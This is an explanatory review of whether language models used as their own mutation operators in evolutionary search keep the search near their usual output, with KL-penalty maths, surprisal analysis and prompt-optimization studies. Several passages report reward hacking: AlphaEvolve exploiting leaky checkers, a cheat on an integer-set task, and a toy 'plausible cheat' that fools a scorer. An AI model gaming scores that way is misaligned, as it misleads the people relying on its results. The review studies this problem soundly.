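# Does using a policy as its own variation operator act as implicit regularization?

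## What does it mean for a policy to be its own variation operator?

Evolutionary search is a family of optimization methods that keep a pool of candidate solutions, make altered copies of the better ones, score the copies and throw away the worst. A candidate can be anything a computer can alter and score, such as a program, an equation, a delivery route or the wording of an instruction. The rule that turns existing candidates into new ones is called the variation operator. For decades, most variation operators made changes without regard to whether they were likely to help, such as flipping a random bit, or cutting two candidates and joining the front of one to the back of the other.

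Around 2022, researchers began to use large language models as variation operators. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) lists one such operator from 2022 and thirteen from 2023. They include FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found new mathematical constructions by having a model rewrite short Python functions. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole code files.

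Unlike random bit-flips, a language model's edits reflect what it has learned about how programs and sentences usually look. Developers who train a language model on a reward often deliberately keep it close to what it had already learned, by adding a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the original. They do this partly to avoid reward hacking, in which outputs raise the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. If a model's learned habits impose the same restraint whenever it serves as the variation operator, then the search is regularized even with no penalty in its objective. Regularization that comes from the search procedure rather than the objective is called implicit regularization.

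### One round of the loop

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) built about the simplest version of such a search. One of their tasks is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate is a Python program that outputs the centres and radii. Its score is the sum of the radii, provided a checker confirms that the circles don't overlap and stay within the square.

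Each round starts from the best program so far, the parent. The loop pastes it into the prompt of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a request to replace the code. The model writes a new program, the child. Beck and colleagues drew 64 or 512 children per round, ran each one once and took the best. In the selection step, that child replaced the parent if it scored at least as high. Only the parent and its score carry over between rounds, and the model's weights never change. The loop never re-measures the parent's score, so where scores are noisy, the parent keeps a score that was high by luck.

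Fourteen rounds of 512 children each, which took under five hours on eight GPUs, produced the best circle packing of any published method. The winning program makes many random starts, runs an off-the-shelf constrained optimizer on each, and finishes with simulated annealing (a standard way of escaping poor local solutions). It reads like something a competent programmer might have written, which makes the regularization idea attractive, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

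Most systems keep a population instead of a single parent. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied fifteen models on eight tasks. They drew parents from the top fifth of the pool, with probability proportional to score, and had the model write ten children in each of thirty generations. A population also lets the operator use more than one parent. A variation operator is usually defined as taking a set of parents and returning a probability distribution over children, a definition that Meyerson and colleagues write out formally. The operator is called mutation when it takes one parent and crossover when it takes two or more. Meyerson and colleagues' own operator concatenates several parents in a prompt and lets the model continue the pattern. They relate it to estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which fit a probability model to good candidates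 and sample from it.

A language model fits this definition because, given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over outputs. It can therefore be treated as a policy, written $\pi(y \mid \text{prompt})$. We call a search self-variation when the policy whose outputs it optimizes, or a frozen copy of that policy, generates the new candidates.

The variation operator includes the prompt as well as the policy's weights. In *EvoX* (2026), for example, the operator is an instruction in the prompt, with separate wordings for local refinement, structural redesign and free-form change. The same weights can therefore produce many distributions, two of which are easy to confuse. The starting model is the distribution of what the policy writes from the bare task, before any selection or training on the reward. The edit distribution is what it writes when the prompt also contains a parent.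 A child can be an ordinary edit of its parent even if the model would almost never produce it from the bare task. Much of the disagreement over implicit regularization depends on this difference.

### Three set-ups

The circle-packing loop and AlphaEvolve both use the most common arrangement, in which a frozen model edits programs or prompts. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They describe its mutations as "not random character flips" but syntax-aware changes informed by the parent programs and the user's advice. When the candidates are prompts, the model that writes an instruction may differ from the model that follows it. Zhang and colleagues evolved instructions for summarizing dialogues and simplifying text, and a fixed model, GPT-4o-mini, always carried them out. GPT-4o-mini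 was also one of the fifteen models that wrote the mutations, and a policy rewrote its own instructions only in the runs where it did both.

A model can also recombine its own answers to a question. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) sampled a population of N answers, repeatedly gave the model random subsets of K answers with a request for an improved one, and after T steps picked one answer at random from the final population. The method uses no external score, so any selection comes from what the model reuses from its earlier answers. With N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.78% to 59.31% on the public set of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzle-solving.

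Such a gain may not come from variation. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) points out that a model which reads four candidate solutions and then answers correctly may have picked a correct one, combined useful steps from flawed ones, or ignored them and solved the problem again. In the last case, the child inherits nothing and is close to one more sample from the starting model. A control in which the model sees no candidates can test for this.

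Recombination can also bypass the model. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) merge, trim and splice a policy's partial solutions, then use the results as final answers or training data. They cut and paste directly where the steps have clean boundaries, and prompt the model to do the merging elsewhere. Only the prompted version is self-variation, because cutting and pasting is a blind edit even when the policy wrote every piece.

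In the remaining arrangement, the search retrains the model on what it finds. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b a single open problem and updated its weights after each of 50 batches of 512 attempts. The operator therefore changes during the search, and the starting model's habits no longer act as a fixed constraint on the candidates. The method includes an explicit penalty for departing from the initial weights' output distribution.

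*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses a hybrid approach, training a small model to suggest strategies that a larger frozen model carries out. Beck and colleagues found no benefit from adding weight updates to their loop. Without the loop, the updates raised the average score on circle packing but lowered the best score.

### KL divergence and the penalized objective

To say that a search stays "near" the starting model, one needs a distance. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $q$ and $p$ over outputs,

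$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from $q$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under $q$ than under $p$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because the average is taken only over outputs from $q$. It is infinite if $q$ can produce an output that has probability zero under $p$. If $q$ always returns one fixed output, the divergence equals that output's surprisal, which is minus its log-probability under $p$. For example, if a model used to give an answer 3% of the time and now always gives it, the divergence is about 3.5 nats.

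Now let $p$ be the starting model and $f(y)$ the score. The penalized objective is

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[f(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

A larger $\beta$ reduces the penalty for distance, so selection is stronger. Venkatraman and colleagues instead use $\beta$ for the multiplier on the KL term, which is the reciprocal of its meaning here. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, where they subtract the KL penalty from each answer's reward during training.

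The distribution that maximizes $J$ has a closed form, the tilt of $p$:

$$q_\beta(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\beta f(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{\beta f(y)}.$$

The proof takes three lines. Taking logarithms of the tilt gives $\beta f(y)=\log\frac{q_\beta(y)}{p(y)}+\log Z$. Substituting this for $f$ in the objective and collecting terms gives

$$J(q)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)\Big].$$

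Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is smallest, at zero, exactly when $q=q_\beta$.

So the penalized optimum multiplies each output's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. An output with zero probability stays at zero however well it scores. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses this closed form to generate practice problems that are hard for a model in training. Instead of training a second model to write the problems, it has a frozen model mutate existing ones, and it accepts or rejects each mutation so as to sample approximately from this tilted distribution. The retraining method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues also uses an exponential factor, weighting each attempt in the update in proportion to $e^{\beta f}$.

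The tilt makes the regularization idea testable. A keep-if-better loop never computes a KL divergence, but it might still converge to a tilted version of some distribution. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) proves that it does under particular assumptions about the noise in the score and about the operator. The loop then tilts the mutation equilibrium, the distribution that repeated mutation converges to without selection. This may not be the starting model. One assumption is reversibility, which means, roughly, that edits from A to B are as frequent as edits from B to A once mutation without selection has settled. Li notes that edits by language models do not satisfy this in general.

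### Four outputs, three strengths of selection

Suppose a model has four possible outputs to some task. A good answer has probability 0.60 and score 1, and a mediocre one has probability 0.37 and score 0.5. A plausible-looking cheat, which fools the scorer and is worth nothing, has probability 0.03 and score 3. A garbled string that happens to crash the scorer in a lucrative way, also worth nothing, has probability one in a billion and score 5. The tilt then gives:

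| Output | Score | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 60% | 57% | 0.09% | about 0 |
| Mediocre answer | 0.5 | 37% | 21% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| Plausible cheat | 3 | 3% | 21% | 99.8% | 6% |
| Garbled string | 5 | 0.0000001% | 0.000005% | 0.07% | 94% |
| Mean score | | 0.875 | 1.32 | 3.00 | 4.88 |
| KL from starting model (nats) | | 0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 19.5 |

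One output overtakes another when $\beta$ times the difference in score exceeds the difference in surprisal. The cheat is 20 times less likely than the good answer and scores 2 points more, so it overtakes the good answer at $\beta=\tfrac12\log 20\approx 1.5$. The garbled string is 30 million times less likely than the cheat and also scores 2 points more, so it doesn't overtake the cheat until $\beta\approx 8.6$.

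Between those two values, the penalty works as hoped against the garbled string but does almost nothing against the cheat, because a model that always produces the cheat is only 3.5 nats from the starting model. The damage also begins early. If the good and mediocre answers are worth exactly what they score, the average true worth of an output falls from 0.785 under the starting model to 0.68 at $\beta=1$ and about 0.001 at $\beta=5$, while the average measured score keeps rising. The penalty discounts outputs that are improbable under the starting model, so it protects against cheating only to the extent that cheating outputs are improbable.

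### What "implicit regularization" can mean

Describing self-variation as implicit regularization may mean making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The most modest claim is that a child written by the model is closer to the model's usual text than a child produced by a blind edit. To test this, one can let the model edit a set of parents, apply random substitutions or splices of similar size to the same parents, and use log-probabilities to compare the surprisal of the two sets of children, ideally with fresh answers as a baseline. Xu and colleagues argue that the surprisal of a sampled answer almost always falls in a narrow band around the average, and that the chance of falling outside it shrinks exponentially with the answer's length, whereas a splice of two answers can land outside it. They offer this argument as motivation, and it rests on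 assumptions about how tokens depend on one another. It also concerns answers sampled from the task alone, so it does not cover a model that is given a parent to edit.

A stronger claim is that repeated search stays near the starting model. Typical edits do not guarantee this, because each edit may be likely given the previous result while a long chain of them can still end up far from that model, particularly if selection keeps favoring edits that lead away. Testing the claim requires measuring the surprisal of the survivors under the starting model after many rounds, or estimating the KL divergence. Comparing runs with and without selection would help separate drift due to the operator from drift due to the score.

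In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) traced 121 runs of 100 iterations each. They found that the line of descent from the starting program to the final best one had a median of 6 edits on mathematical tasks and 4 on competitive programming. If that is normal, selection compounds over far fewer steps than the iteration count suggests, and a search might stay close to where it started only because it had too few steps to move away. Zhang and colleagues found that strong models narrow their search as it goes on while weak ones wander, but they measured how much the candidates differed from one another in meaning or behaviour. That doesn't measure how far the search moved from the starting model's usual output, because a search can narrow to a region that the starting model rarely visits.

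The claim that matters in practice is that nearness to the starting model blocks exploits. In the four-output example, it holds for the garbled string and fails for the cheat. Testing it on real exploits therefore requires evidence about how probable they are under the starting model, compared with honest solutions of similar score, and whether the intended quality falls behind the measured score while the distance is still small. Exploits do occur with frozen operators. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited leaky checkers, such as ones that tested a condition like positivity only at discrete points. Beck and colleagues tightened their checkers after seeing reward hacking on a task about sets of integers. These cases show that the protection is incomplete, but not whether a blind operator or a retrained model would have cheated more.

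The strength of the restraint also matters. Coste and colleagues trained a language model against a learned scorer, with a quarter of the scorer's training labels deliberately wrong, and tried several weights on an explicit KL penalty. The penalty alone stopped true quality from falling as the measured score rose, but only at a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. When they combined five scorers cautiously, a weight of 0.01 was enough. A developer can adjust the weight of an explicit penalty, but a loop like the circle-packing one has no such weight, so the strength of any restraint the operator supplies has to be measured.

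## Do a model's own edits stay closer to its usual text than blind edits?

Xu and colleagues give the most developed argument that a model's own edits stay closer to its usual text than blind edits do, although their aim was to get away from that text. They built Bidirectional Evolutionary Search for problems so hard that a policy almost never samples a correct answer. The method splices answers together to get outside the entropy shell, the band of surprisal where ordinary samples fall. If that works, blind splices lack a restraint that the policy's own sampling has. Xu and colleagues also measured how often several kinds of edit, including edits the policy wrote, leave the band.

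### Why ordinary samples fall in a band

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The surprisal of an answer with $T$ tokens is therefore the sum of the tokens' surprisals, each computed given the tokens before it. Call this sum $S$, and call its average over many samples $H$, the entropy of the answer distribution. Let $Z_t$ be the surprisal of token $t$, let $h_t$ be the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at that point in this particular answer, and let $\bar h_t$ be the average of $h_t$ over all answers. Then

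$$S-H=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(Z_t-h_t)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t-\bar h_t).$$

The sum on the left is the luck in drawing tokens. Each term averages zero given the tokens before it, so the terms mostly cancel, and the chance that they add up to any fixed amount per token shrinks exponentially with $T$. The sum on the right is drift, which comes from differences in how predictable the answers are. Some answers contain passages where the next token is hard to predict and others contain routine algebra, and these differences need not cancel.

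Xu and colleagues assume that the next-token entropy never exceeds some constant $\kappa$, whatever the model has written so far. This limits the drift to $\kappa$ per token. They conclude that nearly all long samples have a surprisal within $\epsilon T$ of $H$ if $\epsilon$ is larger than $\kappa$.

That proviso makes the band very wide. The average surprisal per token is an average of next-token entropies (leaving aside the first token), so it cannot exceed $\kappa$. A band that extends more than $\kappa$ to each side of it therefore reaches down to zero and up to more than twice the average. Because $\kappa$ is a worst case, a single choice among 20 equally likely tokens makes it at least 3 nats, which puts the top of the band above 3 nats per token. In the mathematics solutions that Xu and colleagues sampled, the median was 0.16.

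*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) avoids the problem by proving that the surprisal per token of a long sample converges to the average of $h_t$ along that same sample. The proof requires non-zero token probabilities to stay above some minimum, but it doesn't limit the drift or assume anything about how tokens depend on one another. Because the average is specific to each sample, two ordinary samples from one model can settle at quite different levels. This suggests a sharper test for edits than whether they fall within a common band. Tokens at a bad join should be more surprising than the model's uncertainty at that point would predict, whereas an unusual but coherent answer should show no such excess. Xu and colleagues did not make this comparison.

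### What a splice costs

Take two independent samples and cut both at the same position. Call the opening and ending of one $V$ and $U$, and those of the other $V'$ and $U'$. The splice is $V$ followed by $U'$. Its opening is an ordinary opening, so it adds nothing to the expected surprisal. Its ending is an ordinary ending for $V'$, but the model now has to score it after $V$. The expected increase is therefore

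$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P(V,U')]-H=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(U'\mid V')}{P(U'\mid V)}\right].$$

Now multiply and divide inside the logarithm by $P(U')$, the ending's probability averaged over all openings:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(U'\mid V')}{P(U'\mid V)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(U'\mid V')}{P(U')}\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(U')}{P(U'\mid V)}\right].$$

The first term of the sum is the mutual information between opening and ending, which is how much knowing the opening reduces the ending's surprisal on average, in nats. The second is a KL divergence from randomly paired halves to genuine pairs, so it is never negative. A splice therefore raises expected surprisal by at least the mutual information across the cut.

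Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry the other half, and its ending uses the same method as its opening 99% of the time. The mutual information between opening and ending is 0.64 nats, but a splice adds 2.25 nats of surprisal on average. Half of the splices join matching methods and add none on average, while the mismatched half add 4.5 nats each. Over a 500-token answer, 4.5 nats is 0.009 nats per token, so a solution that switches method halfway might be nonsense to a reader and still have an ordinary average surprisal. Real endings also depend on their openings through symbols and intermediate results, so real splices should add more surprisal than this.

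The identity is exact, but it doesn't show that a splice leaves the band. For that, Xu and colleagues assume that neighbouring tokens share at least $\rho$ nats of mutual information at every position. If one makes $m$ cuts and takes every segment from a different sample, the expected surprisal rises by at least $m\rho$. They prove that the result has a positive chance of landing outside the band if

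$$m\rho>\epsilon T+\log 2.$$

Since $\epsilon$ must exceed $\kappa$, the condition requires cuts at more than a fraction $\kappa/\rho$ of all positions. The actual operators make far fewer. A crossover makes one join and a transplanted step makes two, however long the answer is. Mutual information between two tokens cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 11.8 nats for a vocabulary of 128,000, and the measured median suggests that $\kappa$ is at least about 0.16. Even if $\rho$ were 11.8 nats, two joins could satisfy the condition only in answers shorter than about 150 tokens. If $\rho$ were 1 nat, the limit would be about 12 tokens.

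So the bound does not cover the edits it was supposed to motivate. But the condition is only sufficient, so splices may still leave a realistic band, and we would need to measure whether they do.

### How often edits leave the band

Xu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to sample 4,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. They computed the surprisal per token of each continuation after a shared prefix. They used the middle 80% of these values, from 0.079 to 0.301 nats per token, in place of the theoretical band. They then edited the solutions in three ways and scored the results under the same model. For plain continuation, the model resumed a solution from partway through. A direct splice inserted a segment from another solution at a step boundary. For a prompted rewrite, the model worked the other solution's segment into a new continuation.

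| Edit | Below the band | Within | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain continuation | 8.0% | 81.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct splice | 0.6% | 66.4% | 33.0% |
| Prompted rewrite | 1.7% | 71.0% | 27.3% |

By construction, about 10% of unedited samples lie above the band. Plain continuation matches that figure, as expected, because it is only more sampling. Splices lie above the band three times as often, but two thirds of them stay inside it, which fits the point that one bad join has little effect on the average over a long answer.

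The prompted rewrites matter most for self-variation because they are the only one of the three edits where the model reads existing candidates and writes a new one. Splices exceeded plain continuation by 22.8 percentage points. When the model did the merging, that excess fell by 5.7 points, or a quarter. The direction favours the modest claim that a model's own edits look more typical than blind ones, but the effect is small and uncertain. Xu and colleagues give the number of candidates (1,000) only for plain continuation; if the other edits had as many, the standard error on the 5.7 points would be about 2. They also did not match the edits for size, and a rewrite can change everything after the prefix while a splice inserts one segment.

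A difference in prompts helps explain the rewrites' high surprisal. The model wrote each rewrite with another solution in its prompt, but Xu and colleagues scored it given the problem alone. The concentration argument implies that a rewrite should be typical of what the model writes given the prompt it was written from, but it can still be unusual given only the problem. This is the gap between the edit distribution and the starting model. Any search that shows the model its earlier candidates creates this gap with a single edit, before selection or a long chain of edits has any effect.

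Text can also have high surprisal without being unnatural. A correct solution by a method the model rarely uses will have high surprisal throughout, and so will a solution full of unusual numbers or names. Xu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and dropped the least likely tokens at each step, which favours probable wording, so their band reflects more predictable text than the unmodified model would produce. Human writing can fall outside such bands too. Mudireddy and colleagues note that many tools for detecting AI-written text rely on differences in perplexity (the exponential of surprisal per token) between human and machine writing.

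A splice can be harmless, as one of Xu and colleagues' worked examples shows. The question asks for the record label of the artist who first recorded the album *Back to Bedlam*. One attempt identified James Blunt but settled on Atlantic Records. Another found that both Atlantic and Custard Records were involved but also gave a wrong answer. Transplanting the step about both labels into the other attempt led to the correct answer, Custard. Xu and colleagues do not report the surprisal of this answer, but it would not seem strange to a reader.

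### Keeping what made the parent good

A model's edits may also do less damage than blind edits, which is a more practical reason to prefer them. A fair comparison has to hold the size of the change fixed, because an operator that barely changes anything will preserve quality trivially. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) did this in *ELMER* for programs that decide every hour whether to open or close long and short positions in futures contracts. They ran parent and child on the same historical prices and defined the distance between them as the share of hours at which their signals differed.

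The operator is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It edits a plain-English description of the strategy, then compiles it into code. The comparison baseline makes hand-designed random edits to the program's syntax tree, which are blind even though they always yield a valid program. A matched model was also trained on the same transitions and preferences to write code directly.

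For changes affecting up to a quarter of the signals, the English edits preserved more of the parent's fitness than the syntax-tree edits, and "generally more" than the matched code-writing model's edits. Among the English edits, 9% produced a child that still ran but lost more than one point of Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility), against 14% of the syntax-tree edits. The size of the change in code also predicted the change in behaviour better, with a rank correlation of 0.88 against 0.44. Averaged over 1,000 evaluations, the best validation Sharpe ratio found so far was 0.75 with the English edits, 0.69 with the code-writing model and 0.57 with the syntax-tree edits.

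This is good evidence that a learned operator can beat a blind one, but weaker evidence about the edits a pretrained model makes without further training. As an operator, the untrained Qwen3-8B had a negative average Sharpe ratio on both validation and test data. To make the training examples, Siper and colleagues damaged good programs with syntax-tree edits and reversed the sequence, so the model learned from edits that mostly improve fitness. That training could account for much of the advantage over random edits. The comparison with the code-writing model controls for it, but the gain in search efficiency in that comparison was only just statistically significant. They also did not measure surprisal, so an edit that preserves fitness could still be one the original model would rarely write.

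### Prompts that read like language and prompts that don't

The contrast is starker in prompt optimization, where searches that change tokens without regard to fluency often produce gibberish that works. An early example is *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which used reinforcement learning to train a small network, attached to a frozen language model, to choose prompt tokens. One of the prompts it found for changing the sentiment of a review was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Such prompts kept much of their effect when used with other language models.

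The RLPrompt prompts had an average perplexity of 254,000 under GPT-2. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary equal probability would have a lower perplexity, about 50,000. Restricting each choice to GPT-2's 20 most likely next tokens reduced perplexity to 82, but it also reduced the combined score for content, style and fluency from 61.4 to about 47.

One of the three hand-written prompts in the same experiment, a plain English request for a more positive or more negative rewrite, scored 62.3, so a fluent prompt could do as well as the gibberish. The restricted search could not find that prompt because it tried only five-token prompts and excluded any token GPT-2 did not expect next. Fluency alone therefore does not explain the 14-point gap.

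Blind deletion can do better than RLPrompt. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) tests PromptQuine, an evolutionary search that starts from a prompt containing a worked example and mutates it only by removing one to four random tokens. The paper compares PromptQuine with EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, evolutionary searches in which a language model writes the prompts. The table gives average accuracy on six text-classification tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

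| Method | How it changes the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One worked example, unedited | no change | 69.6% |
| RLPrompt | trained network picks tokens | 67.5% |
| EvoPrompt | language model writes | 73.6% |
| Promptbreeder | language model writes | 75.8% |
| PromptQuine | random deletion | 77.5% |

With four worked examples, PromptQuine reached 81.3% and Promptbreeder 75.2%. But PromptQuine edited the examples themselves, while for the searches in which a model writes the edits, Wang and colleagues appended the resulting instructions to unedited examples. On rewriting reviews with the same Llama model, the gap was smaller, at 61.0 against 59.1. When each method could pick the best of 32 outputs, the gap nearly disappeared, at 72.1 against 71.8.

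In a pilot study, Wang and colleagues also pruned a familiar instruction down to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", which raised accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%. The pruned instruction is ungrammatical, but its meaning is still clear. Random deletion can only produce a subsequence of the original, so the starting prompt limits this blind operator's edits, rather than a model's probabilities.

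Token searches rarely return a fluent prompt, even though one can be just as good. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) took a natural prompt and searched for another whose outputs would match its outputs as closely as possible. The natural prompt was itself a perfect solution, with zero divergence, but the search still produced strings like "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". These prompts produced similar outputs but relied on tokens that are rare in the training data, and simple classifiers could tell them from natural prompts by the model's internal activations. Nothing in the objective rewarded gibberish, so the explanation must lie in how the search moves and how many solutions it can run into.

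*Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports that over 99.5% of natural prompts can lose tokens without changing the model's output. On average, 24 of 39 tokens could be removed. A search that scores prompts only by the model's response therefore doesn't favor grammatical prompts over ungrammatical ones that produce the same response, and ungrammatical strings vastly outnumber grammatical ones. An operator that proposes fluent text biases the search toward grammatical prompts, which the score alone does not do.

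*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) puts that preference into the objective and compares different operators. Given an answer $a$, it searches for a question $q$ that makes both $P(a\mid q)$ and $P(q)$ large, where $P(q)$ is a language model's probability for the question. The target distribution, proportional to $P(q)\,P(a\mid q)$, tilts the model's distribution over questions, using $\log P(a\mid q)$ as the score and $\beta=1$. In the paper's own method, a language model proposes each replacement or inserted token from the surrounding text, and a rule accepts or rejects the change. The main alternative is a gradient search, which uses the model to predict which token swaps would improve the objective but does not draw tokens according to their probability in context.

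On 371 questions from a trivia dataset, the model-proposed edits produced the most fluent questions, close in fluency to human-written ones, though the model was slightly less confident of the answer. The gradient search still produced clearly less fluent questions, even with $P(q)$ in its objective. So an explicit preference for natural text was not enough when the operator was bad at finding such text.

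That comparison does not show that the operator produced all of the fluency, however. The acceptance rule corrects for whatever the operator tends to propose, so in a long enough run the operator would affect only the speed of the search, and the fluency would come entirely from $P(q)$. Their method also started from a fluent question, generated by a model trained to write questions backwards from answers, while the gradient search started from random tokens. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that starting from such a question greatly improves the other methods too.

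## Where does a model drift when it keeps rewriting its own output?

If the survivors of a scored search look alike, the score may have favored that kind of candidate, or the model may tend to write that kind of edit regardless of the score. Removing selection separates the two explanations. The experimenter asks the model to edit a text, accepts whatever comes back, and repeats the process on the result. Since no edit is selected over another, any consistent drift must come from the operator.

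Each text in such a sequence depends only on the one before it, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. Write $K(y'\mid y)$ for the probability that one edit turns $y$ into $y'$. A distribution $\pi$ is stationary if another edit leaves it unchanged:

$$\pi(y')=\sum_y \pi(y)\,K(y'\mid y).$$

If the chain approaches the same $\pi$ from every starting text, then $\pi$ is the mutation equilibrium.

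This definition does not include how often the model produces each solution from scratch. Suppose a model writing from scratch solves a task with a loop 70% of the time and with recursion 30% of the time. When it edits a loop, it switches to recursion 1% of the time, and when it edits a recursive solution, it switches to a loop 20% of the time. At equilibrium, equal numbers of solutions switch in each direction, so the share of loops is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, regardless of the initial 70%. If both switching rates were 5%, the share would be 50%.

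### Bayesian learners return to their prior

In one idealized case, the equilibrium does match the starting model. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies how a language changes when each generation learns it from the last. Each learner sees data $d$ (sentences), infers a hypothesis $h$ (a language) and produces new data for the next learner. All learners share a prior $P(h)$, which describes what they find easy to learn. They infer $h$ by sampling from the posterior, $P(h\mid d)=P(d\mid h)P(h)/P(d)$.

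Suppose the current learner's hypothesis follows the prior. Its data then follow $P(d)=\sum_h P(d\mid h)P(h)$, and the next learner's hypothesis has the distribution

$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h).$$

So the prior is stationary for hypotheses, and $P(d)$ is stationary for data. The chain converges to these distributions from any starting point if it can get from every hypothesis to every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. The influence of the first learner's data fades because they enter the chain only once, while every learner applies the prior again.

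To apply this to a language model, let $d$ be a text and $h$ something that lies behind it, such as the method a solution uses. Imagine a model that reads a parent, samples a guess at its method and writes a fresh solution by that method. The stationary distribution $P(d)$ is then what the model writes with no parent to read, which is the starting model. The chain is also reversible, as Li's result requires, because

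$$P(d)\,K(d'\mid d)=\sum_h P(h)\,P(d\mid h)\,P(d'\mid h)$$

stays the same when $d$ and $d'$ trade places. This is the best case for implicit regularization, since every edit would pull the search back toward the starting model.

### Conditions a prompted model may break

The proof assumes that learners share a prior, know how the previous learner produced its data, and sample from the posterior instead of picking the most likely hypothesis. It also assumes that the chain has no traps or fixed cycles. A frozen model with a fixed prompt plausibly keeps the same prior at every step, but the other assumptions are less certain to hold.

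A model told to make a small change or an improvement, rather than to draw a fresh sample from the same source, may keep most of the parent's wording or shift the text in a direction of its own. The proof then no longer guarantees that the starting model's distribution is stationary.

Picking the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling can change the result a great deal. Griffiths and Kalish analyzed two languages that agree about some objects and differ about the rest, with speakers who occasionally make errors. Suppose the languages agree about half of the objects, the error rate is 5% and the prior favors the first language by 60 to 40. Learners who sample settle on the first language 60% of the time. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, learners who always pick the more likely language settle on it about 95% of the time, because they return to it whenever they see an object the languages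 agree about. The figure would be the same with a prior of 55% or 90%, so the result shows which language the prior favors but not by how much.

A model can behave like this even when its sampling settings allow randomness. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran iterated learning on GPT-4 with fixed weights, assuming that a model learns from its prompt roughly as a Bayesian would. In one task, the prompt reported how many of a set of coin flips came up heads and asked for a prediction about a larger set. A computer then simulated new flips at the predicted rate, and the results went into the next prompt. The chains ended near all heads or all tails, as they would if the model's prior were concentrated on completely biased coins. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the theory of iterated learning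 to retraining, where each model is trained on its predecessor's output.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, repeated the task on six models at temperature 1, with ten flips per round, and found another explanation. GPT-4o-mini behaved as though it generated each flip using the observed proportion of heads as the probability of heads. Under that rule the expected number of heads never changes, but a chain that reaches ten heads or ten tails stays there. A chain that starts from seven heads ends at all heads 70% of the time and at all tails 30% of the time. Repeated sampling produces these extremes, so they are not evidence of the model's prior about coins.

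Cui and Yu therefore propose varying the start and checking whether the chains still end in the same place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed on the coin task, while GPT-4o-mini failed. All six models passed on a second task, about life expectancy. So the same model can act like a posterior sampler on one task and not on another, and a chain that settles does not necessarily reflect the model's habits.

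### Chains of program edits

The most direct evidence about evolutionary search comes from *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026). The researchers used a small programming language for an agent that moves around a grid, with if-statements, loops, tests such as "is there a wall to the left?" and actions such as turning. At each step they asked a model to mutate the current program, and they accepted any valid result. Each chain of mutations ran until 300 had been accepted.

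They counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons. A skeleton keeps the control flow but replaces each action, direction, test and logical operator with a blank of that type. "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard to the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right".

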